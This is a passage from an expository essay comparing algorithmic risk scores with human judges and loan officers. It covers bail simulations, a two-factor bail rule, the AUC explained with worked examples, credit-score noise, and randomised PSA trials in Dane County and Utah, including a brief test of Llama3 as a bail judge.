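In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. If a court jails 250 of every 1,000 defendants and the rest miss 100 hearings, the algorithm could at best have cut missed hearings to about 75 with the same number jailed, or cut the number jailed to about 145 with the same number of missed hearings. They also report that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that racial disparities in jailing could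 shrink at the same time.

The second result is a problem for the empathy argument, which starts from people like GH whom an institution refused without good reason. In this example, the judges jail about 105 more people than the algorithm would without preventing any more missed hearings, even though the judges, unlike the algorithm, could at least in principle empathise.

### What judges did with the riskiest defendants

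The judges made their worst errors with the defendants the algorithm ranked riskiest. They released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. Across the upper part of the ranking, release rates changed little as risk rose. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a 75% forecast risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk.

Strictness didn't fix this, because the additional people the strict judges jailed came from across the risk distribution, including the low-risk end. If the strict judges had shared the lenient judges' ranking and only used a lower threshold, those additional people would have been the riskiest of the defendants the lenient judges released.

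Judges seem to misjudge risk partly because they give too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. The 21-year-old accused of shoplifting would probably benefit from this, while a man with a clean record and a more serious charge would suffer. Judges could have had a good reason if they were trying to prevent violence rather than missed hearings, but the algorithm's ranking could also have reduced violent crime, so this is a weak justification.

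Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It outperformed the judges. The model reproduced their habits only as far as the recorded facts could explain them, and left out whatever made a judge treat two similar files differently.

That result suggests that, for the judges as a group, the useful impressions from meeting defendants did not outweigh the misleading ones. The copy leaves out whatever a judge picks up at the hearing, such as remorse, a nervous manner or a plausible explanation, as well as her tiredness and mood. If those impressions had helped more than they misled, the copy should have done worse than the judge. Some judges may still have read defendants well.

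### A rule with two factors

The advantage does not depend on a sophisticated algorithm. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built a bail rule that uses only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates. They started with 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large city's prosecutor, fitted a logistic regression, rescaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers.

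| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

A judge adds the two numbers and releases anyone who scores below a chosen threshold, which Jung and colleagues set at 10.5 in their illustration. The 21-year-old from the invented hearing has missed one court date, so he scores 12 and would have to pay bail. He would be released if he had missed no court dates, with a score of 6, or if he were 26, with a score of 10. At his age, one missed hearing makes the difference between release and bail, and the rule doesn't consider why he missed it.

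In the real cases, judges released 69% of defendants without bail and set bail for the other 31%, more than half of whom never got out. Jung and colleagues estimate that with the rule, judges could have released 84% without bail, and the share of all defendants who missed court would have risen from 13.3% to 13.6%. That is roughly one more missed hearing for every 50 people spared bail. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, used 64 features and did almost no better than the rule.

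These estimates also had to account for selective labels. When the rule agreed with the judge's decision, Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome. When the rule would have released someone for whom the judge set bail, they used a statistical model to estimate how that person would have behaved, assuming that he resembled released defendants with the same recorded features. This correction fails if judges act on information missing from the files, so Jung and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each judge. If hidden information mattered a great deal, the results should have shifted systematically with the judge's release rate. They concluded that their findings were robust to hidden information.

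The rule seems to do better than judges mainly because it is consistent. Some judges in these cases released more than 90% of defendants and others only half, so a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on which judge heard the case. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one. For nearly every judge with at least 1,000 cases, Jung and colleagues found a threshold at which the rule would have released more defendants than the judge did, with fewer missed hearings.

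Even without an algorithm, a judge may not weigh the whole person but use a crude formula that nobody has tested and no defendant can read. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes earlier research on British bail decisions, which found that judges relied on a few cues and checked them in a consistent order. In one of these experiments, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. In a 1975 study the paper also cites, judges said they considered a wide range of factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

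### Telling a mistake from a different priority

A judge may be strict because she forecasts poorly, or because she considers missed hearings more serious than her colleagues do and so accepts less risk. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test to distinguish these two explanations.

Suppose a judge releases most of one group of defendants, and 40% of those she releases miss court. She jails most of a second group, although, judging by the records of more lenient judges, no more than 25% of the people she jails would have missed court. No single risk threshold can explain both choices, because one strict enough to jail the second group would have jailed the first too. Unless she has a reason other than risk to treat the groups differently, she has misjudged who is risky. The test therefore needs an assumption about which characteristics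 a judge may legitimately consider for reasons other than risk.

Using the same New York data as Kleinberg and colleagues, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. This is a minimum because the test counts a judge as mistaken only if no set of priorities could explain her decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, suggest that such mistakes persist despite experience because the task requires reasoning about probabilities, which nearly everyone finds hard.

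Rambachan then examined what would happen if an algorithm replaced judges' decisions. Replacing only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving everything to them. Replacing all of their decisions gave ambiguous results that depended on how heavily one weighs jailing people against releasing people who then miss court. This is a more modest conclusion than Kleinberg and colleagues' headline figures suggest. It favours correcting judges in the kinds of case where they demonstrably make mistakes, such as high-risk defendants on minor charges, over taking every decision away from them.

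A study of parole in New York State is consistent with the bail research. Howard (2023) reports that researchers used machine learning to analyse the parole board's decisions and concluded that it could safely have released many more people. They conservatively estimated that it could have more than doubled its release rate. One might expect human judgement to do better in parole than in bail decisions, because parole boards, unlike bail judges, are supposed to assess a prisoner's character.

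Some comparisons favour judges over algorithms. An analysis of the PSA trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that the tool's recommendations were harsher than judges' own decisions and more often wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from hundreds of thousands of local cases, but most courts use a simple tool like the PSA, sometimes far from where its developers collected their data. A study in which an excellent algorithm beats judges therefore does not show whether the tool a county can buy would also beat them in its intended use.

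In laboratory comparisons, too, members of the public who were given the same short list of facts that a tool uses, such as age and criminal history, sometimes forecast reoffending as accurately as the tool and sometimes did worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that people did best in an experiment where they learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. A clean list of relevant facts also gives people an advantage they wouldn't have in court, where the useful information is mixed with police reports, victims' statements and the look on the defendant's face.

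### What an accuracy figure means for one defendant

Researchers usually summarise a tool's accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well the tool ranks people by risk. Among all pairs of one person who missed court and one who came back, the AUC is the share in which the person who missed court had the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

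Suppose a tool scores five released defendants on their risk of missing court. The two who missed court scored 5 and 2, and the three who came back scored 1, 3 and 4. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who came back gives six pairs, and the tool ranks a pair correctly when the one who missed court has the higher score. The 5 is higher than all three scores of those who came back, and the 2 is higher only than the 1. The tool therefore ranks four of the six pairs correctly, which gives it an AUC of 0.67.

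Deployed tools typically achieve something similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the following results from earlier reviews.

| Tools reviewed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Nine sentencing tools, only studies with more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Nine tools in 13 countries (older review), any offence | 0.66 on average |
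| The same review, violent offences | 0.72 on average |
| The same review, sexual offences | 0.74 on average |

In the study with the 0.42 result, the tool ranked people slightly worse than chance. The range is narrower in the larger studies, which suggests that some of the extreme results came from small samples.

A high-scoring defendant's chance of missing court depends partly on how common missed hearings are, so an AUC of 0.68 doesn't mean that his chance is 68%. Nor does it mean that the tool is right about 68% of defendants. Suppose a tool with that AUC scores 1,000 released defendants, 150 of whom miss court. If the scores of those who miss court and those who appear follow bell curves with the same spread, the 200 people with the highest scores will include about 57 who miss court and 143 who appear.

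The tool's scores have some predictive value, since people in the top fifth for risk miss court about 29% of the time, compared with 12% for everyone else. The scores are useful for deciding who should get reminders or help with transport, but they are a poor basis for jailing someone. A court that detained all 200 people in the top fifth would prevent 57 missed hearings but also jail 143 people who would have attended, and 93 of the people it released would still miss court.

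So if the 21-year-old is in the top fifth, he will probably still return to court. His lawyer would do better to ask what proportion of local defendants with his scores missed court than to ask about the AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool could have an excellent AUC and still estimate everyone's risk at twice its true level. Testing calibration means checking the predicted percentages against actual outcomes, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies do it.

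Published accuracy figures come mostly from people whom a court released, so they don't show how well a tool ranks the people whom judges detained. An average can also hide differences between groups. In a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, accuracy was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, but three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour.

This is consistent with the finding that algorithms rank defendants better than judges do, because the task is hard for both. Whether a defendant returns to court depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as a changed shift at work or a sick child, and neither a judge nor a formula can foresee them at the hearing. Cen and Raghavan's point about uncertainty applies here because a court can use the best available forecast and still know rather little about the defendant.

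More sophisticated software may not help much. Machine learning improves most on older methods when it has very detailed data, such as images, sound or text, but a criminal-risk file usually holds a short list of facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods in tests on such files, which fits with how well the two-factor rule did.

### Noisy scores and thin credit files

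In lending, too, the facts on file seem to matter more than the formula. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used American credit scores are noisier indicators of default risk for groups that lenders have historically under-served. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), they worked with anonymised credit data on 50 million people and used a marketing dataset to identify borrowers' income, race and ethnicity.

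Blattner and Nelson also had to estimate whether people who were refused mortgages would have repaid them. A refused applicant may have had a car loan, and people who keep up with their car payments tend to keep up with their mortgages. Blattner and Nelson could therefore base their estimates on how applicants had repaid other loans. This method works only for people who had borrowed elsewhere, so it is weakest for those with the least credit history.

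Credit scores were less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers. Blattner and Nelson found that most of the noise came from the credit reports, because many people in these groups have "thin" files, with few past loans or payments to learn from. The formula could also suit other people better, for instance because the law prevents lenders from including race in it, but they found that this was not the main problem.

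A noisy score can do harm even when it is right on average. Suppose the lender described earlier, with its 20% threshold, has 1,000 applicants with full credit files, half with a 10% risk of default and half with a 40% risk. It refuses only the riskier 500, of whom 300 would have repaid. Another 1,000 applicants have the same mix of risks but thin files, so they all get a forecast of 25%. The lender refuses all of them, including 750 who would have repaid.

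The two groups are equally reliable, and the forecast is correct on average for both, but the second group has two and a half times as many wrongful refusals. At a more generous threshold of 30%, the noise would have the opposite effect, because the lender would approve everyone with a thin file, including the 500 who are likely to get into trouble. Noise therefore harms good applicants most when lenders are cautious. Blattner and Nelson conclude that the difference in information is an important cause of unequal and inefficient lending.

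A better model can't extract much from a file with almost nothing in it. A lender can ask for other records, such as rent payments or bank statements, or make the kind of small trial loan that Yang and colleagues describe. GH's problem was slightly different, because her file contained a damaging fact but not the fact that explained it. Somebody has to add information in that case too.

### Lenders who read the borrower's story

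People can sometimes supply what a score lacks. Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (*Screening Peers Softly*, 2016) studied Prosper.com, a website where members of the public lend money to strangers. Lenders could see a borrower's broad credit category but not her exact credit score. They could also see "soft" information, which the borrower supplied and was hard to verify. GH's letter would count as soft information.

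Iyer and colleagues found that these lenders predicted default with 45% greater accuracy than the borrower's exact credit score, which the lenders weren't allowed to see. The lenders were amateurs judging strangers, and at first sight this is the best result for human judgement in any of these records.

The researchers also calculated how well a statistician could have forecast default using all the standard financial information about each borrower, and the lenders achieved 87% of that predictive power. The lenders did beat the credit score, which reduces a borrower's history to one number, but a bank could have improved on the score by slightly more if it had used all the standard financial data.

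Still, the soft information seems to have helped, and it mattered more for weaker borrowers. This makes sense because a borrower with a default on her file has more to explain than one with an excellent record, so she gains more from being heard and the lender learns more from listening. It suggests that an institution with limited staff should have them read statements from applicants whom the score would refuse or nearly refuse, rather than from a random sample.

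However, a bank couldn't expect the same result from an ordinary loan officer. Each forecast on Prosper combined the views of many lenders, so one person's odd reaction to a borrower's story could be cancelled out by someone else's. The lenders were also risking their own money. The study shows that people found something useful in what borrowers provided, but not that they found it by empathising. A lender who noticed from an applicant's statement that she had planned her repayments carefully would forecast better whether or not he had imagined her situation. A language model could read the same statement, though Iyer and colleagues' results can't show how well it would forecast.

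### Blame and other things the outcomes leave out

All of these studies measure a decision by what the person went on to do, which leaves out the judge's reasons. Suppose two defendants have identical scores and each has missed one hearing, the first because he was in hospital and the second because he was out drinking. Both would come back if released. One judge releases the man who was in hospital and jails the drinker, while another judge does the opposite. The first judge recognised an excuse, and the second apparently punished a man for being ill. A researcher who counts outcomes will still rate them as equally good, because each made one correct release and one wrongful refusal.

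D'Cruz and colleagues want to keep a human in the decision because of that difference. They conceded from the start that software may forecast better, so the New York results don't refute their argument. The results don't support it either, because the researchers didn't measure whether judges recognize excuses better than software does. To measure this, researchers would need to record each defendant's explanation, check whether it was true, and ask people who did not know the outcome whether it excused him. They could then see whether judges released defendants with good excuses more often than a score-based rule would have.

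Judges may also have good reasons to release a riskier person and jail a safer one. Suppose one defendant has a 35% risk of missing court and is the only carer for two small children, while another has a 30% risk and no dependants. Jailing the first would do far more harm, so a judge who releases only the first may be making the better decision, despite getting the order of risk wrong. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem because the algorithm predicts only one of the outcomes the judge cares about.

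Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrower task there than at sentencing. They also checked whether concern for defendants with jobs or families could explain the algorithm's advantage, and found that the advantage remained. But some considerations that judges weigh and the algorithm leaves out, usually including a defendant's excuse, are not recorded in the case file.

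Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of the people they released missed court. The files contain little evidence for the defence that this was a moral choice, made because those defendants had good explanations for earlier missed hearings. Judges did tend to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, but a minor charge doesn't excuse an earlier missed hearing.

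## Randomised trials of people deciding with a score

An algorithm that ranks defendants in old files better than judges do may still make no difference in court. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see the score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first they know of to do this with an algorithmic risk score in a real criminal court. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier, but later research mostly used court records or surveys with hypothetical cases. Imai and colleagues say that research has generally neglected whether algorithms help people decide better, and they name a 2019 study by Green and Chen as an exception.

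### How the Dane County trial worked

In Dane County, a person under arrest soon appears before a commissioner, a judicial officer whom most of the research papers call a judge. The commissioner chooses between a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money with the court to be released. Cash bail is milder than detention because some defendants pay it and go home. In this trial, a wrongful refusal therefore means requiring cash from someone who would have attended court and committed no new crime on a signature bond. A wrongful grant means giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new crime.

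A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Other staff worked out the PSA scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the record they were based on and a bail recommendation that the county's own decision-making framework derived from the scores. Prosecutors could not choose which half of the trial a case went into because they did not know which number was coming next. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up.

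With or without the printout, the judge had information that the PSA leaves out. She always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes told her how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest. A defendant who had a good reason for missing an earlier hearing could have raised it then. Imai and colleagues had no access to this information, so the trial cannot show how often anyone offered an excuse or whether the judge accepted it.

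Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes one such hearing. According to the complaint, the defendant had thrown a woman to the floor, punched her and taken her phone when she called the emergency services. He had also missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, while his public defender asked for a "second chance" on a signature bond. The official deciding the case thought it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA.

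### How far the judge followed the score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They worked out the PSA recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
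| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| **Total cases** | | **943** | **948** |

Without the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases, while the recommendation was cash bail in about 37%. She agreed with the recommendation 69.9% of the time without seeing it and 75.5% of the time when she saw it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points.

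The judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of all cases with or without the PSA, but seeing it changed which defendants had to pay. When the recommendation was cash bail, the share who had to pay rose from 43% to 52%. When it was a signature bond, the share fell from 15% to 11%.

If the PSA had identified the right people, this reshuffling would have improved her decisions. The selective labels problem makes this hard to check, but Ben-Michael and colleagues got around it by using the trial's random assignment of cases.

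Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. In the half without the PSA, 600 people receive signature bonds and stay out of trouble, while in the half with it, 620 do. Because the two halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, the judge must have wrongly refused 20 fewer of them with the PSA. If 800 people in each half would behave well, wrongful refusals fell from 200 to 180, and if 850 would, they fell from 250 to 230. The difference is 20 either way, so the researchers can measure the improvement without knowing how many people would behave well.

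In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the share of wrongful refusals, the share of wrongful grants or the two combined. This was true for missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes. They also found little sign that the judge was good at choosing when to depart from the recommendation. In an earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they called only suggestive, that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

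The design has two weaknesses. A judge who sees scores in half her cases may start to apply the same reasoning in the other half, which would make the PSA's effect look too small. The method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only by changing the judge's decision. The defendant in the Urban Milwaukee story heard the official say he was going along with the PSA, and a person who learns that his score is favourable might conceivably behave differently. Both problems are probably minor. The measured effect may depend more on the particular judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how different judges' biases could alter it.

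Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which showing the PSA would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only when a defendant had fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new crime, as well as a violence flag. The gain was only about one fewer mistake per 100 cases. The rule resembles Morin-Martel's proposal for software that warns judges only when their decisions conflict sharply with a forecast, but the finding supports warnings only about risky defendants.

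### How the score would have done alone

In Dane County, no case was decided by the PSA alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still put limits on how well it would have done alone, because its recommendation often matched the judge's decision. When the two match, whether on cash bail or a signature bond, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they differ.

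In 195 of the cases that the judge decided without the PSA, she gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail. The files record how these people behaved. Suppose 130 stayed out of trouble and 65 committed a new crime. Following the PSA would then have added 130 wrongful refusals and avoided 65 wrongful grants.

In another 89 cases, the judge demanded cash although the recommendation was a signature bond. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on one, so the calculation has to cover both extremes.

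| Change from following the PSA instead of the judge | If all 89 would have behaved well | If all 89 would have committed a new crime |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 41 more | 130 more |
| Wrongful grants | 65 fewer | 24 more |
| **All mistakes** | **24 fewer** | **154 more** |

In this example, following the PSA certainly leads to more wrongful refusals, but it might lead to more or fewer mistakes overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the real outcomes and narrowed the range of possible results by combining information from both halves of the trial.

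They found that following the PSA in every case would have led to substantially more wrongful refusals than the judge's own decisions did. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants, which is worrying because the county adopted the PSA partly out of concern about racial disparities. They found no clear difference in wrongful grants. For new violent crime, following the PSA alone would also have led to more mistakes in total.

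In the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) focus on new crime and reach similar conclusions. But they still use only the interim data, and they describe their results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final analysis.

### When the judge is the better choice

Whether the judge or the PSA does better depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful grant. In the example above, even at the extreme that most favours the PSA, following it adds 41 wrongful refusals and avoids 65 wrongful grants. The judge is therefore certain to be the better choice if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times (65 ÷ 41) as bad as a wrongful grant.

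Ben-Michael and colleagues made this calculation with the real data and allowed for statistical uncertainty.

| Outcome the court wants to prevent | The judge is preferable if a wrongful refusal is at least this many times as bad as a wrongful grant |
|---|---|
| Missed hearing | 1.63 |
| New crime | 1.78 |
| New violent crime | 0.35 |

Below these ratios, the data do not show which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly preferable.

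For violent crime, the judge is preferable if a new crime is up to nearly three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. Many people would consider a violent crime far worse than that, and for them the comparison is inconclusive. The ratio is low because only about 5% of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. Nearly everyone required to post bail would therefore have stayed non-violent anyway, and the PSA would have led to more such demands.

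The other two ratios favour the judge only if one thinks the court should rarely demand cash bail. By the reasoning behind the lender's threshold formula, someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is 1.78 times as bad as a new crime should want cash bail only for defendants with more than a 64% risk of committing one. Only a quarter of these defendants committed a new crime, so few can have had such a high risk. A court that never demanded cash might then do better than either the judge or the PSA. Imai and colleagues similarly suggested in their first paper that decisions to jail people might be too harsh with or without the PSA.

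The judge's advantage could therefore come from being more lenient, even if she was no better at ranking defendants by risk. Suppose two decision-makers rank 100 defendants in the same order of risk, and 25 of the 100 would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. One decision-maker demands cash from the riskiest 25, of whom 10 would commit a crime, and the other demands it from the riskiest 37, of whom 13 would.

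| | Cash bail for the riskiest 25 | Cash bail for the riskiest 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 15 | 24 |
| Wrongful grants | 15 | 12 |
| **All mistakes** | **30** | **36** |

The stricter decision-maker makes more mistakes even though both rank people the same way. Dane County could have made its recommendations more lenient by changing the framework that turns PSA scores into advice, without changing the scores. The trial doesn't show whether the judge would still have done better than the more lenient recommendations.

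### A language model in the judge's place

The same method can test software that played no part in the trial, if researchers can work out what it would have recommended in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama3, an open language model made by Meta. They instructed it to act as a judge in Dane County and gave it the facts about each defendant that go into the PSA. They asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It was to require cash bail if the risk of missed hearings or new crime was too high, and to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high.

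Llama3 was harsher than the judge and would have made substantially more wrongful refusals, both overall and in every group of defendants the study examined. The study found no clear difference in wrongful grants.

This is good evidence against asking a general-purpose model for bail decisions on the basis of a short criminal record. It is much weaker evidence of what language models could do with better instructions and more information. The prompt did not specify what level of risk was too high, and Ben-Michael and colleagues had not trained Llama3 on local outcomes. They also did not give it the police officer's account or anything from the defence, although language models are good at reading such material. Llama3 is now more than two years old, and a fair test of a current model would give it everything the judge had, including any explanation of an earlier missed hearing.

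### The final results

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the trial's final results to the county in January 2024, before either version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper came out. The PSA had moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got signature bonds without the PSA and 45% with it. Most of the others faced bail of $500 or less.

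These changes had no detectable effect on defendants' outcomes. Of the defendants whose judge saw the PSA, 28% committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of those whose judge did not. Danser and colleagues also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

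Danser and colleagues offer two explanations that they consider likely but not certain. The first is that the PSA may have been poor at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in Dane County. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Selective labels may explain part of this, since if a judge releases only the most promising high-scoring defendants, high scores will seem to indicate less risk than they do. But the judge gave most defendants signature bonds, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

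Their other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that about 95% of defendants would behave the same on a signature bond as under, say, a low cash bail, and that the other 5% would misbehave only on the signature bond. If the PSA changed the decision for 6 defendants in every 100, and bail mattered to 5% of them, it could have changed the outcome for only about 3 defendants in every 1,000, so even an excellent score would have been unlikely to produce a visible improvement.

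A trial with loan officers could turn out very differently. Someone who does not get a loan cannot default on it, so any score that changes lending decisions will also change the lender's losses. The method for counting wrongful refusals would still work, because a lender that showed its officers the score for a random half of applicants would have about the same number of reliable applicants in each half. To learn whether a human helps someone like GH, the lender would also have to vary whether the officer spoke to the applicant, since an officer who sees only the same credit file has no extra information about her partner.

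### Why the trial and the simulations disagree

In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm did much better than New York's judges, but in Dane County the judge seems to have done at least as well as the PSA. Both results can be right because the studies compared different things.

One difference is that Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on local cases, while the PSA uses the same weights everywhere and seems to have worked rather badly in Dane County. The PSA's simplicity may not be the main problem, since Jung and colleagues' two-factor rule did well. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, though, they fitted their rule to cases from the city where they tested it.

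The decisions also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated jailing defendants, who cannot miss a hearing while in jail. In Dane County, the choice was between a signature bond and cash bail. That choice left many defendants free and apparently changed the behaviour of few of them.

The results also depend on the risk threshold for recommending jail or cash bail. For their headline crime figure, Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail constant, so the algorithm could outperform judges only by choosing better whom to jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with the county's existing recommendations, under which about 12 more defendants in every 100 would have faced cash bail than under the judge. This is a fair test of what would have happened if the county had followed its own tool, but not of whether a forecast can rank defendants better than a judge.

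The small effect on decisions in Dane County is fairly typical. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. An institution therefore can't expect the gains predicted in a simulation just from giving its staff a better forecast.

### Judges who never met the defendant

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial by the same group in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. A judge logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. She could also search for the defendant's criminal record, but neither the defendant nor any lawyer spoke to her. The researchers obtained the files that the judges read, so they do not have to account for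 what a judge might have noticed at a hearing.

The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, which is the opposite of what happened in Dane County. The table leaves out the few defendants whom Utah judges held without bail.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| How the judge decided | Hearing | Paper file |
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | About 63% | About 66% |
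| Judge released without cash bail, PSA not shown | 75% | 18% |
| Judge released without cash bail, PSA shown | 74% | 24% |
| Judge demanded cash bail although the PSA recommended release, PSA not shown | 9% | 53% |
| The same, PSA shown | 7% | 46% |

The recommendations were about equally strict in the two places, but the judges differed in how strict they were. In Utah, showing judges the PSA made them more lenient, so a score can help defendants when judges start out much stricter than the formula. Judges who saw a recommendation of release still demanded cash most of the time.

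The trials can't show whether the Dane County judge was more lenient because she met the people she was judging, as D'Cruz and colleagues would expect. The counties have different laws, customs and defendants, and nobody randomly assigned cases to a hearing or a paper file. Her leniency also doesn't show that she judged people more accurately. To learn what a hearing contributes, a court would have to have the same judges decide some cases after a hearing and others from the file alone, with the cases assigned randomly.

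The Utah data weakly suggest that judges noticed something the PSA missed. Among defendants whose PSA results favoured release, but whose judges had not seen those results, 14.0% of those who faced cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those who did not. The judges may have found real warning signs in the officers' accounts, or cash bail itself may have made rearrest more likely, for instance because some defendants lost their jobs while in jail. Either way, most of the defendants who faced cash bail were not arrested again in those two years.

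### Forecasting what a decision would change

A forecast of what a defendant will do if released leaves out whether cash bail would change that behaviour. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types by whether they would be arrested again with and without cash bail.

| Type | On release without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
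| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |

Cash bail prevents crime only among "preventable" defendants. It needlessly burdens "safe" defendants, does not stop "hopeless" ones from offending and makes "backlash" ones more likely to offend. A risk score cannot distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, because both would be arrested again if released. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each type. They have worked out how to evaluate decisions this way but have not built such a score for any court.

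Their point also applies to missed hearings. Suppose two men each have a 60% risk of missing court. One doesn't take the hearing seriously, but would turn up if he stood to lose $300. The other works irregular shifts and loses track of dates, so demanding $300 would only make him poorer, but a text reminder might get him there. The PSA could give both men the same score. A judge could tell them apart by asking why they had missed court before, if they answered honestly. A program could ask the same question, and a court could test either approach by checking whether the people it chose for reminders then turned up more often.

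## How officials and lenders use their discretion in practice

Showing judges the PSA made no measurable difference to their mistakes in Dane County, but the trial took place in only one county, where the tool was new. Other courts have used scores for years and have recorded thousands of overrides. If D'Cruz and colleagues are right about what a human adds, some of these overrides should be cases in which an official saw that a bad score had a good explanation.

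### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. The city built a tool that gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of new crime. It recommended detention only for people with the highest new-crime score. Judges could override its recommendation for any reason, although the law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

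| Tool's recommendation | Defendants released | Defendants detained |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 |
| Detain | 3,142 | 2,721 |

Judges went against the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released more than half of the people it recommended detaining, but an even larger number of people were detained when it had recommended release. Judges may not have intended all of these detentions, because the detained include people who did not pay the bail a judge had set.

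Of the 3,142 people whom judges released against the tool's advice, 29% missed court or were arrested again. The other 2,200 or so would have been wrongly refused release if judges had followed the tool. But judges might have done just as well by picking high-scoring defendants at random, so these figures alone don't show that their discretion helped.

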